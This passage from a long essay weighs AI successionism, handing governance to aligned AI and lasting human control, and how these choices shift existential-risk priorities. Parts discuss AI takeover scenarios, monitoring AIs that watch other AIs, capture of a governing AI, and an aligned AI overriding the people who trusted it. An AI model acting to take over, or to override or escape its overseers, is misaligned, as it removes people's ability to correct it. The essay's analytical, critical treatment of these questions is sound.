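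This kind of compromise gives Moorhouse and MacAskill some hope, because a minority who cared about making the distant future as good as possible could shape most of it without persuading everyone else. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests a similar deal may be possible between people who want the future to remain recognisably human and people who want successors radically different from us.

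Now suppose 8% of the population are "objectors" who used to be homebodies. They believe the digital minds the expanders plan to create would be slaves, and they consider this an atrocity. Each group starts with galaxies in proportion to its numbers, so the homebodies have 52, the expanders 40 and the objectors 8.

The homebodies need only one of their 52 galaxies. If they give the other 51 to the expanders, the objectors will see an atrocity in 91 galaxies instead of 40. If they leave the 51 empty, the expanders lose more than half of what they could have had. No division can please both groups. The objectors cannot offer the expanders a trade either, because the expanders want only galaxies, and giving them the objectors' eight would make the atrocity larger.

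A deal may still be possible if the expanders can change what the objectors object to. Suppose letting every digital mind refuse work and leave would make each galaxy 5% less valuable to the expanders. Their 91 galaxies would still be worth as much to them as about 86 were before the change, far more than the 40 they began with. But if the objectors think creating digital minds is wrong in itself, no such change will satisfy them.

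Strong moral feelings also make people vulnerable to threats. Someone who cares nothing about digital minds could threaten to enslave billions of them unless people who do care paid. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider threats a serious weakness of relying on compromise, since they could cancel out the gains from trade or leave the world worse than if nobody had bargained.

A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 describes an extreme case, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose negotiations begin from a lottery that gives each person an equal chance of becoming dictator, and 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else. For the other 99%, heaven is worth 1, an empty universe 0 and hell −100. If they would all create the same heaven, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. They would slightly prefer an empty universe to the lottery, so the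 1% can demand control of practically everything in return for not creating hell.

The lottery between homebodies and expanders carried no such danger, because the worst either group could get was nothing. Compromise is much safer if the starting rules forbid outcomes that are worse than nothing for some of the people involved. But those rules cannot come entirely from trade, and people with different values may disagree about what to forbid.

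### Whose values AI systems reflect now

Companies that train AI already have to decide whose values count, and they seem to make some of these decisions unintentionally. GPT-4o, for example, weights Japanese and American lives unequally. No company would announce that as a policy, and few Japanese people would endorse it.

The language people use can also affect a model's answers. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (2025), Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang gave psychological tests in English and Chinese to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Both models put more emphasis on relationships and the context of events when they answered in Chinese, and more on the independent individual when they answered in English. When it answered in Chinese, GPT was also more likely to recommend advertisements that appealed to relationships. A bilingual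 person who asked the same model for advice about leaving home might therefore get a different emphasis in each language without noticing.

This could be helpful if each answer suited the person who asked. But language is a poor guide to someone's values, since English speakers in Lagos, Delhi and Texas disagree about many things. A Meta study, *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models.

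That lack of variety makes the problem hard to correct with ordinary human feedback. Developers often ask people to choose the best of several answers from a model. Suppose a young man asks whether to take a job abroad, and every answer tells him to follow his dreams. A rater who thinks the man should first ask who will look after his parents cannot express that by choosing among them. Recruiting raters from more countries would not help much unless the model also offered a wider range of answers.

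Measurements of a model's cultural values can also be misleading. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the results changed considerably with the format of the questions. A model that resembled a culture on some issues did not reliably resemble it on others, and telling a model to answer from a particular culture's point of view had erratic effects. This casts doubt on precise claims that a model has, say, Swedish values, though not on the finding that models offer a narrower range of answers than people want. Yudkowsky's proposal also looks very distant, because present systems cannot dependably represent what people think now, let alone what they would think under better conditions.

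### Those whom "human values" may leave out

Animals have interests but cannot vote, trade resources or explain what they want. The Arbital page gives three reasons not to extrapolate their wishes alongside ours. First, people might regret including them. Second, their idealised wishes might be alarming, since animals with superhuman powers could choose to rule over other suffering animals. Third, people who care about animals can use their own influence to protect them.

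The page acknowledges that the first two reasons could equally justify an AI project in ignoring everyone except its own members. It therefore relies heavily on the fact that animals do not fund AI projects and will not be angry about being excluded. But the page would count babies and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because it would be unkind to ignore powerless people, and the same could be said of ignoring chimpanzees.

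Animals could still be protected if the procedure excluded them. Most people would presumably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligence, so a minority that strongly objected could be enough to stop it. This protection would be weaker for wild animals, since most people would rather leave wild habitats alone.

Future people are harder to include, because the choices of living people affect who will exist and what they will value. If groups received influence in proportion to their number of future descendants, each group would have a reason to have as many children as possible and raise them to agree with it. But leaving future people out lets one generation decide for trillions of later people. Yudkowsky hopes that living people's idealised wishes would include letting later generations rethink things, but a generation that was sure of its values might not want to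 allow that.

Conscious AI systems would have interests of their own, and because they could be copied, they raise the problem of numbers in an extreme form. If every conscious copy counted as much as a person, a company could outvote a country by running enough copies on rented computers. Giving the copies no weight would let people create vast numbers of conscious minds and use them however they liked. People could instead give AI systems legal protection but no vote, as they do with children, although children get the vote when they grow up.

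## Three contested futures: AI successors, handover to aligned AI, and lasting human control

People who want conscious AI systems to vote picture them sharing power with humans. Others would let AI run the world, but they disagree about whether humans need to be part of it. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity in control of the future, even if humans die out. Handover means deliberately giving aligned AI systems lasting control over collective decisions to serve human interests. In the autumn of 2026, several prominent people at AI companies said publicly that humans should stay in control.

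Scott Alexander finds handover plausible and objects when critics treat its supporters as allies of the successionists. In his view, AI safety exists to prevent AI from killing people or overriding their interests. Successionists might welcome a world without humans, which supporters of handover would consider a failure.

### AI as a worthy successor

Successionists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and the next step in cosmic evolution, according to a Vox definition that Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. They think AI systems could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values.

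Anyone who argues this way needs a standard for calling the successor morally superior. If the successor is better because it is kinder and fairer, people are judging it by human values, and some of those values would survive in it. If no human can recognise the standard, people cannot tell a better AI from one that is merely different.

Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI research firm, has proposed a standard for a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future course of life. It must at least be conscious and keep developing new powers, but it need not care about music, justice or human beings. The puppet shows in Soares's parable fail the first condition, and an AI that turned a galaxy into gravel and then stopped would fail the second.

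Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues more from inevitability. He says that no single authority or shared opinion governs the world, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence, and that they will not stop at the human level. Since the most intelligent beings tend to gain power and resources over time, he concludes that either AI or people augmented by AI will succeed us. He thinks people can choose whether to see these successors as offspring to be proud of or strangers to fear.

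The argument's first and last steps are the weakest. Governments that agreed about little else still signed a treaty banning biological weapons, so a divided world can sometimes refuse a technology. Greater intelligence does not always bring power, since physicists do not rule over less intelligent people. However, humans do rule over chimpanzees, and a superintelligence might be further above us than we are above them. Even if succession is inevitable, that is no reason to hurry it, just as people still go to the doctor although everyone eventually dies.

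Some successionists describe replacement as humanity's purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), an essay about attitudes among AI developers in San Francisco, quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who says that "man evolved to mine the silicon." Davis calls humans a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main software. Elon Musk has used the same comparison. But engineers write a bootloader for that purpose, while evolution had no plan for humans. Teslo does not think successionism is common, though she has overheard people say that human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed.

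The best case for successionism looks much like the world of musical machines. Consciousness, the growth of knowledge, and perhaps some things people love would continue, but human families and friendships would end with the humans. If the successor turned out to be less worthy than it had seemed, no humans would be left to correct the mistake.

Successionists also need to say who would agree to AI replacing humanity. Billions of people could in principle freely decide to have no children, but a company that built a successor and released it would be deciding for all of them. A vote would not solve this, because a majority cannot consent to death on the minority's behalf.

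Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley want to replace humanity. Some want to build entirely new minds that would displace us as an invasive species displaces native animals. Others reject that plan but hope to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres counts both groups as pro-extinctionist and expects them to argue mainly about which kind of replacement is best. One of Torres's examples is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has said people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence and has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised after death.

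Many people who want to enhance themselves say that ordinary humans could live alongside posthumans. Torres finds this implausible, because humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted. MacAskill's estimate of how little humans need counts against that prediction, at least once a civilisation has spread beyond Earth. Torres also too readily infers what people want from what may happen. Someone can hope to upload her own mind without wanting her neighbours to disappear, even if uploading would make life harder for them.

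But Torres is right that people can lose their values without being replaced by an alien machine. Uploads who edited their minds every year to compete with one another could drift as far from present values as the fiftieth generation did. Someone applying the preservation criterion should worry about such uploads as well as about a newly built AI.

### Letting aligned AI govern

Alexander's case for handover rests on the liberal view of the state, which he prefers, as something like a service that provides order, coordination and redistribution so that individuals can pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with the view that the state is the highest expression of a people's life, which would make rule by outsiders a humiliation. People would let robots collect the rubbish if robots did it better, and he sees no reason to treat legislation differently.

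The comparison with rubbish collectors overlooks a difference in power. A town that dislikes its collectors can hire others because they do not control the council, the courts and the police. A government of AI systems might control all of these, and people would then have to rely on its willingness to give up power.

Alexander describes five possible arrangements, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", is meant to prevent a few people from seizing power once AI replaces soldiers and workers. Requiring the president, the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs to approve every order would not be enough, since they could conspire to rule together. Requiring approval from half of all voters might work, but he doubts that any country would adopt such a rule. He would instead align the AI soldiers with democracy itself, so that they would refuse to take part in a coup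 no matter who ordered it.

The name seems to refer to Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army long saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic. That army overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. AI soldiers loyal to democracy would also have to judge when a government had stopped being democratic, and nobody could overrule them. If a president postponed an election for six months after an earthquake, they would have to decide whether this was prudence or the start of a dictatorship.

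Voters could also elect an AI as president. Alexander imagines an American election in which four human politicians run against a perfectly aligned version of Claude, which cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with the voter more than the others do. He points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama were not looking for a president who resembled them. People could consent to this by voting and change their minds at the next election. But if the AI governed well and won ten elections in a row, few living politicians would have any experience running the country.

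A third arrangement gives every citizen an AI representative. The citizen might train it with a questionnaire, or by naming a favourite commentator and listing where the two of them disagree. It would read every bill, bargain with everyone else's representatives, and vote as the citizen would with more knowledge and time. It could notice, for example, that a bill with "homelessness" in its title would give nearly all its money to a lobby group. This is similar to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, but a living person could look at the AI's vote and override it.

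Under the strongest arrangement, which Alexander calls "God", people would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo reads him as favouring this version, and says it is unclear how anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

Kokotajlo distinguishes between letting AI systems make decisions and being at the mercy of AI systems that might betray people, which helps to compare these proposals. With Kemalist AI, humans still pass every law, but they depend completely on the army's loyalty. With AI representatives, machines make most decisions, but people could still stop them if humans controlled the police and the power stations. Under "God", people would give up both their decisions and their protection against betrayal.

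### How far anyone could trust a virtuous AI

Forethought's essay on handover is concerned more with the quality of future moral decisions than with who gets what they want now. Its author expects most future minds to be digital and thinks vast numbers of them may depend on whether the people or machines in charge make good moral decisions. AI systems that were wise, virtuous and willing to reflect might make better decisions than humans. They would look for moral truths if there are any, and for a fair compromise between people's values if there are not. The author supports handover only if people have guarantees that the AI systems have these qualities.

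Readers of the essay doubted that anyone could obtain such guarantees. People disagree, for example, about whether it is good to create additional happy lives, so they have no agreed answer to check an AI's answer against. One reader argued that a being without a body, which faces no risk of death, might not understand what is at stake in a moral decision. Another replied that people's sense of the stakes is also unreliable. People could still test easier things, such as whether an AI keeps promises when it would gain by breaking them, but passing would be weak evidence that it would judge wisely about the far future.

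Another reader worried that whoever could alter the AI would control every institution at once. For example, a company might train an AI to be virtuous, persuade the public to give it power, and then change its goals. The author answered that an AI under a corporation's control would not count as virtuous, so the argument for trusting a virtuous AI did not apply to it. That reply does not address the possibility that an AI is virtuous at the handover and someone alters it years later.

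The reader added that someone would almost certainly succeed, given enough time. If the chance of capture is 0.1% every year, the chance that nobody succeeds in a thousand years is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so capture is more likely than not. But if improving security halves the yearly chance every century, the total risk over all future centuries is only about 18%. Permanent handover therefore requires security that keeps improving, which is a stricter requirement than an AI that is safe at first.

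Another objection, which concerns the preservation criterion directly, is that an AI aligned with human values would face a conflict if it discovered that the moral truth was quite different. Following human values would defeat much of Forethought's purpose, while following the moral truth would mean overriding the people who trusted it. Alexander's service provider is supposed to look after human interests, but Forethought's wise ruler might decide that other interests matter more, and handover would then lead to something close to succession.

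If there is no moral truth, the compromise the AI would seek also requires knowing what people value. One reader said that people often tell him why he voted for Brexit and are always wrong. A superintelligence might guess better, but his vote is consistent with many different values, and an AI that asked him would learn more. Some supporters of handover expect aligned AI systems to be frightened by the pace of progress, slow it down, interview people about their values, and avoid large or permanent changes until they understand the answers.

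On this account, the AI systems might eventually hand decisions back, so people should keep their parliaments and courts in working order. A critic replied that the institutions could survive while the people in them forgot how to govern. A surgeon who has spent twenty years approving a robot's plans may still comment on them intelligently, but she should not suddenly take over an operation. To be able to reverse a handover, people would have to keep making some difficult decisions themselves, even when the AI would make them better.

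### Consent and self-determination

Teslo objects even to a handover that goes well. In the optimistic vision she describes, people are kept in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover. An employee of a large AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of how handover would work.

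Governments could respond to her complaint about consent by holding referendums, requiring large majorities, and beginning with a trial period. That would be far more consent than anyone has sought so far, but it could not settle the matter for people born later, who would inherit a government they had never chosen. Every constitution raises this problem, and most deal with it by allowing amendments, which a permanent handover would rule out. John Stuart Mill thought that people could not use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. His argument counts against any choice that removes all later choices, even one that gives power to a kind AI rather than a slave owner.

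Self-determination is harder to provide. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, one reader pointed out that most humans already have almost no influence on politics, yet make many decisions about their own lives. A kind AI emperor might leave them freer than present governments do. Someone who mainly wants to choose her work, friends and religion could accept that arrangement, but someone who values belonging to a people that governs itself could not, even if her own vote has never changed a result. Another reader quoted the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi's remark that a marsh pheasant walks ten steps for every peck of food and would still rather not live in a cage.

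Teslo also asks how people could remain useful to one another if machines did all the work. This serious problem could also arise under human control, because human rulers who used superintelligence to run hospitals and farms would make just as many nurses and farmers unnecessary. Rejecting handover would not solve the problem unless people also limited what AI was allowed to do.

### Keeping humans in charge

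Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 against what he calls the AI industry's "silent consensus", the belief that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. As The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people hold this belief because they think the outcome is unavoidable, not because they think it is good.

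Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from the lecture, gives his own views and not OpenAI's. It describes much the same gradual displacement that Kulveit and colleagues fear, with competition pushing owners to let AI systems run their companies. Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously if the AI systems held them in high regard, but he objects that humans would no longer direct events either way.

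Like Alexander, Ball warns in *These Parchment Barriers* that AI could free rulers from needing the people's cooperation. Alexander concludes that machines must be loyal to democracy because people can no longer enforce it, while Ball wants new institutions that would let people keep their influence.

Dean Ball's reasons for human primacy are partly historical. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argues that humans built civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on directing it, though AI systems may join what remains a human conversation. This history gives people some standing to direct civilisation but little guidance on how to do it, and the Salient complains that Ball's humanism has no place for virtue.

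Ball also thinks that the industry has overestimated the speed of displacement. He said that people who heard five or ten years ago what today's AI systems could do would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is fair evidence against confident forecasts, but humans could still lose control completely, even if slowly. The Harvard Crimson also reports that Ball admitted he might be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies started to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

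According to The Salient, a student magazine, Ball would consider restricting knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalising the industry. He would use agreements and incentives to avoid driving dangerous development underground, as drug bans have done to the drug trade. The magazine objects that this could create a monopoly run at everyone else's expense. Its account is hostile, but the problem is real. Ball's own team considers the concentration of power the largest long-run risk, and measures that keep AI away from reckless companies could also put it in the hands of a few officials, which would preserve human control but exclude most people from it.

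### Limits on how far AI may surpass people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed the company to keeping humans in control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond control if it vastly exceeded human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI says it would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future.

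This makes control a condition of acceptable AI even when the AI has the right goals. Alexander would reject this condition because he values control mainly as a means to good government. A doctor who knows far more than her patient can still serve him well. But the patient can get a second opinion from someone with similar training, while people under a superintelligence would have to get one from another superintelligence.

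OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model would have a lower perplexity. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models.

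Perplexity, a score for predicting text, does not by itself show how far a model surpasses people at planning or persuasion. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should lie, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that broke it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published a different plan on the same day. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

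A limit on AI's power that is set relative to people can also rise because people change. Ball hopes AI will help us become "a new kind of man, not a transhuman, but a man expanded". OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, a statement of his team's principles, says human institutions should keep primacy even if they evolve in ways that seem alien today. If humans enhanced themselves for centuries to supervise ever more powerful machines, they might stay in control but lose most of their present values. Torres would see this as another way for humans to be replaced.

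### Whether human control could last

Other researchers at the leading companies have taken similar positions. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disavows the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people should keep control with the help of AI systems that monitor others. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. He does not think this will happen on the present course, and expects people to lose control quickly instead.

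Barak's plan makes control harder to distinguish from handover. If no human can follow what an advanced AI is doing, people have to rely on what a monitoring AI reports. They already trust the monitor in Kokotajlo's sense, although they still make the decisions. The plan is safer than "God" because developers can use simpler monitors that they understand better, set several to check one another, and switch them off. These advantages shrink as the monitored systems become more capable than the monitors.

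Mowshowitz objects that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to handover he has seen is worse or too unstable to last. He thinks most AI companies know that the public does not want handover but have no better plan. The instability comes from the same competition that drives gradual displacement. If one country let AI generals decide in a second what took other countries an hour, the others would have a reason to follow. An agreement to keep humans in charge would therefore have to hold everywhere for as long as the technology existed. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the same problem, also predicts strong economic incentives to let AI systems run companies, and perhaps armies and governments, and finds flaws in the existing proposals for staying in control.

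This does not make human control impossible. Countries have kept other burdensome rules for a long time when they could detect and punish cheating, and a country that relied on AI generals would risk losing control to them. But lasting control would need such enforcement, and its supporters have so far mostly described commitments. A ban on superintelligence would also need inspectors and penalties. A later generation could lift the ban, which is a clear advantage because creating a superintelligence may be irreversible. But a ban would deprive people of the medicines and wealth that such an AI might have produced.

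Amodei also rejects government by AI. He argues that supporters of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions than democracy can make, and that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, whether to a machine or a king. He distinguishes government by AI from letting AI design a drug or drive a car. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* answers that a truly democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that nobody voted for the attempt. The objection applies equally to OpenAI, since a company can promise to leave people in charge of the future after making one of the largest decisions about it without them.

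Lasting human control would preserve human beings and their power to change course, unless a few people took that power for themselves. It would not guarantee kindness to animals or conscious machines. Those machines would also have the same complaint about consent that Teslo makes on behalf of humans.

### How the five versions judge the three futures

How these futures fare under the preservation criterion depends on which of its five versions one applies. The table covers the case where each future goes roughly as its supporters hope: the successor is conscious and worthy by Faggella's standard, the governing AI really cares about people, and humans remain in control without destroying themselves.

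| What must continue | AI successors | Handover to aligned AI | Lasting human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's values as they are** | Fails. Most people today want humanity to go on. | Passes in part. The AI can protect most of what people value now, but not self-government. | Uncertain. People may abandon today's values themselves. |
| **What people would endorse on reflection** | Passes only if people would favour the successor after reflection. | Passes if the AI judges correctly what people would endorse. | Uncertain. People in control may never reflect, or may ignore the result. |
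| **The process of revising values** | Passes only if the successors keep revising and their revisions count as a continuation of ours. | Passes if people can still change the AI's course. Fails under a permanent "God". | Passes if power is widely shared. Fails if a small group fixes its own values. |
| **Humans as the ones who value** | Fails if humans die out, unless "human" includes the successors. | Passes. | Passes. |
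| **Humans in control** | Fails. | Fails if the handover is permanent. | Passes by definition. |

Succession does worst of the three futures, but two of the verdicts on it depend on who counts as "we". Someone who regards AI systems as descendants, as Hanson does, can say that the process of revision continues in them, but that would not satisfy a parent who wants her own grandchildren to inherit the Earth.

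Handover and human control get different results in almost every row. For example, a population might be one that would oppose factory farming after careful thought but never gives it that thought. An aligned AI that closed the farms would satisfy the second version of the criterion and violate the last, while human voters who kept them open would do the reverse. Alexander's AI representatives might avoid the conflict by presenting the arguments to each citizen and letting citizens cast the final vote, but the farms would stay open if most citizens ignored the arguments.

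## How the criterion changes priorities among existential risks

Governments and charities cannot work equally hard against every disaster. An asteroid, an engineered plague, an AI takeover and a permanent dictatorship could each end the future people now hope for, but each would leave different things behind. Someone who judges disasters by how many people survive may ignore the dictatorship, while a supporter of the preservation criterion may fear it as much as the plague. A utilitarian who expects an AI takeover to produce happy machines may worry mainly about the asteroid.

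### Astronomical waste and maxipok

The standard argument for putting existential risks first starts from the size of the universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He counted about 10^13 stars, assumed that very advanced technology could get 10^42 computer operations per second from each, and allowed 10^17 per second for a human brain. That is enough for 10^38 simulated people at a time. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster would therefore lose about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. Even with only biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss would be more than ten trillion lives a second.

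Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay to expansion would last only years or decades. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that time, which equals the expected loss from one percentage point of existential risk. He therefore held that reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, and that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their priority "number one, two, three and four".

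The argument also works for people who value friendship or beauty as well as happiness, provided they think more is always better and distant goods count as much as present ones. It has less force for people whose goals could be met within one galaxy. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, explains that many writers now use the phrase for the value lost if civilisation never expands or expands badly. Bostrom originally used it for the value lost when expansion starts late.

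The argument supports Bostrom's maxipok rule of thumb, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An asteroid that killed everyone would clearly be such a catastrophe, but whether an AI takeover would be one depends on how good the future the AI would create is.

### Comparing an asteroid with an AI takeover

A simple model shows how much depends on that judgement. Let an empty future be worth 0, a human-guided future h and an AI-guided future a. The loss would be h if an asteroid ended all intelligent life from Earth, but only h − a if AI took over, because an AI civilisation would carry on.

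In the table, h is 1, the chance of the asteroid striking this century is 1%, and the chance of the takeover is 10%. These numbers are illustrative. The real risk from asteroids is far lower, though a plague that left no successors would do the same damage in the model.

| Value of an AI-guided future (a) | Cost of a takeover (h − a) | Expected loss from the asteroid | Expected loss from a takeover |
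|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

If a is 0, removing the risk of a takeover is worth ten times as much as removing the risk of the asteroid. At 0.9, removing either risk is worth the same. At 1.2, a takeover would improve the future, so only the asteroid would be worth preventing.

The AI systems could be the same in every row. A strict supporter of the preservation criterion gives no credit to a future that human values did not help shape, so they would use the first row even for a galaxy of happy machines. A utilitarian who agreed with Barnett might use the third. Christiano's guess that unaligned AI would recover about a quarter of the lost value gives an expected loss of 0.075. These people could agree on every prediction and still fund different causes.

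Someone who is unsure which standard is right could average the two. Equal confidence in 0 and 0.9 gives 0.45, so the expected loss from a takeover is 0.055, still more than five times the loss from the asteroid. Moderate confidence in the preservation criterion is therefore enough to rank takeover well above the asteroid, at least with these probabilities. But the average assumes that both standards measure value on the same scale, and philosophers disagree about whether one exists.

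The same subtraction works for a permanent dictatorship. If the dictator's future is worth d, the loss from his success is h − d. Someone who cares only about human survival would set d equal to h and see no loss. A liberal democrat who thinks the values that matter would be gone might set d close to 0. The preservation criterion can therefore raise the priority of preventing a dictatorship, even one that kills nobody.

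If humans die out, another civilisation may take their place. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates that other animals would more likely than not develop a civilisation if only humans died out. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did so. Suppose that a future with humans is worth 1, and that a plague kills every human but leaves a 60% chance of a later civilisation worth 0.5. The future without humans then has an expected value of 0.3, so the plague reduces the value of the future by 0.7 instead of 1.

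An AI takeover might leave no such second chance. AI systems that covered the Earth with factories would prevent another species from evolving there, and they could also occupy stars that aliens would have put to better use. An impartial observer who saw no value in the AI's own future would therefore consider a takeover worse than the plague. A strict supporter of the preservation criterion would count both disasters as a loss of the full 1, because a civilisation of clever octopuses would not have inherited its values from humans.

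### Surviving and flourishing

The model assumes that the human future has a fixed value. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that people can also make the future better, and that this may matter more than protecting it. He calls avoiding a nearly worthless future "Surviving" and improving the future we get if we survive "Flourishing".

The expected value of the future is then roughly S × F, where S is the probability of surviving this century and F is the average value of the future if we do, as a share of the best that is feasible. MacAskill illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which gives the future a value of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Making survival certain would raise the value to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Keeping the same chance of survival but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising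 F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as making survival certain.

The ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. This is why, in the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill could say that this step of his argument requires only that existential risk this century be below 90%. He said the 20% in his example was illustrative and his own estimate was a little lower. The ratio is 9,801 when S is 99% and F is 1%, but only 1.9 when they are 65% and 50%, the most cautious pair that Forethought considers.

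The ranking of priorities therefore depends heavily on F. MacAskill's figure is low because he thinks near-best futures are rare and people would probably not aim for them. Someone who thinks that a happy, free society around one star would contain most of what matters might set F at 90%. Guaranteeing survival would then add 0.18 and raising F to 100% would add only 0.08, so survival would come first. A supporter of the preservation criterion may well set F this high, because human values already shape the future in such a society.

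The division between surviving and flourishing also differs from the division between extinction and survival. Forethought counts a future as nearly worthless only if its value is between −0.1% and 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. If the average human future is worth 10% of the best, an AI civilisation needs to be worth only slightly more than a hundredth of the average human future to count as surviving. A takeover that killed everyone but produced enough happy machines to pass that threshold would be a failure of flourishing. Much of the damage from a takeover may therefore fall on the larger side of the comparison, so the figure of 36 does not show that preventing an AI takeover is a minor problem.

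Forethought adds a reason to think that saving the world is worth less than it seems. A world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk 20%. But if people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that their world is the badly run one, and the expected value of F drops to 1.9%, about a fifth of what they thought.

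Flourishing may also be more neglected than survival. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so Americans should in principle be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They spend far less than that, but fear of death could lead them to spend much more as the danger becomes clearer, whereas few people will ever feel as strongly about how distant galaxies are used.

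It is hard to know how to promote flourishing. A company can invest in alignment research and a country can stockpile masks without anyone else's agreement, but rules for space or for the rights of digital minds need many governments to cooperate. Living people may also have selfish reasons to oppose such rules. New fields take years to develop, and superintelligence might arrive first. MacAskill considers this difficulty the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that flourishing is in the same range of importance as survival.

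### Why some longtermists now worry less about extinction

This way of thinking has become common among longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. In a 2026 online discussion, one longtermist said that a decade earlier the movement had mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. The same person said that many longtermists now gave more attention to dangers such as extreme concentration of power, though few had explained the change in terms of the very long run.

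The participant suggested several causes. Language models understand people's goals better than many had expected, which makes an AI with wholly alien aims seem less likely. AI has improved gradually enough for ambitious people to see that controlling it would be valuable, but quickly enough to leave governments less time to respond. The US government had also become unusually hostile to AI safety laws and had less regard for the separation of powers. The participant also suspected less respectable causes. Political division makes threats to democracy feel urgent, and warnings about them win more allies than warnings about extinction.

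MacAskill replied that AI safety was never mainly about extinction in the sense that matters for the long run. He said that AI would still spread to the stars in nearly every takeover, so the question is who will guide the future. Even if a plague wiped out humanity, another technological species would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He gave a less than 1% chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop life that began on Earth from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that something by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of its civilisation.

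Which problem is bigger depends on how much value is at stake as well as on these two probabilities. A 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1% of the future's value. Events with a 50% chance of happening would match that if they changed the future's value by 2% on average, and MacAskill plainly expects larger changes than that. He accepts that the figure for these events should be lowered because people are unsure whether their actions will make the future better or worse, but he thinks the reduction is too small to reverse the comparison.

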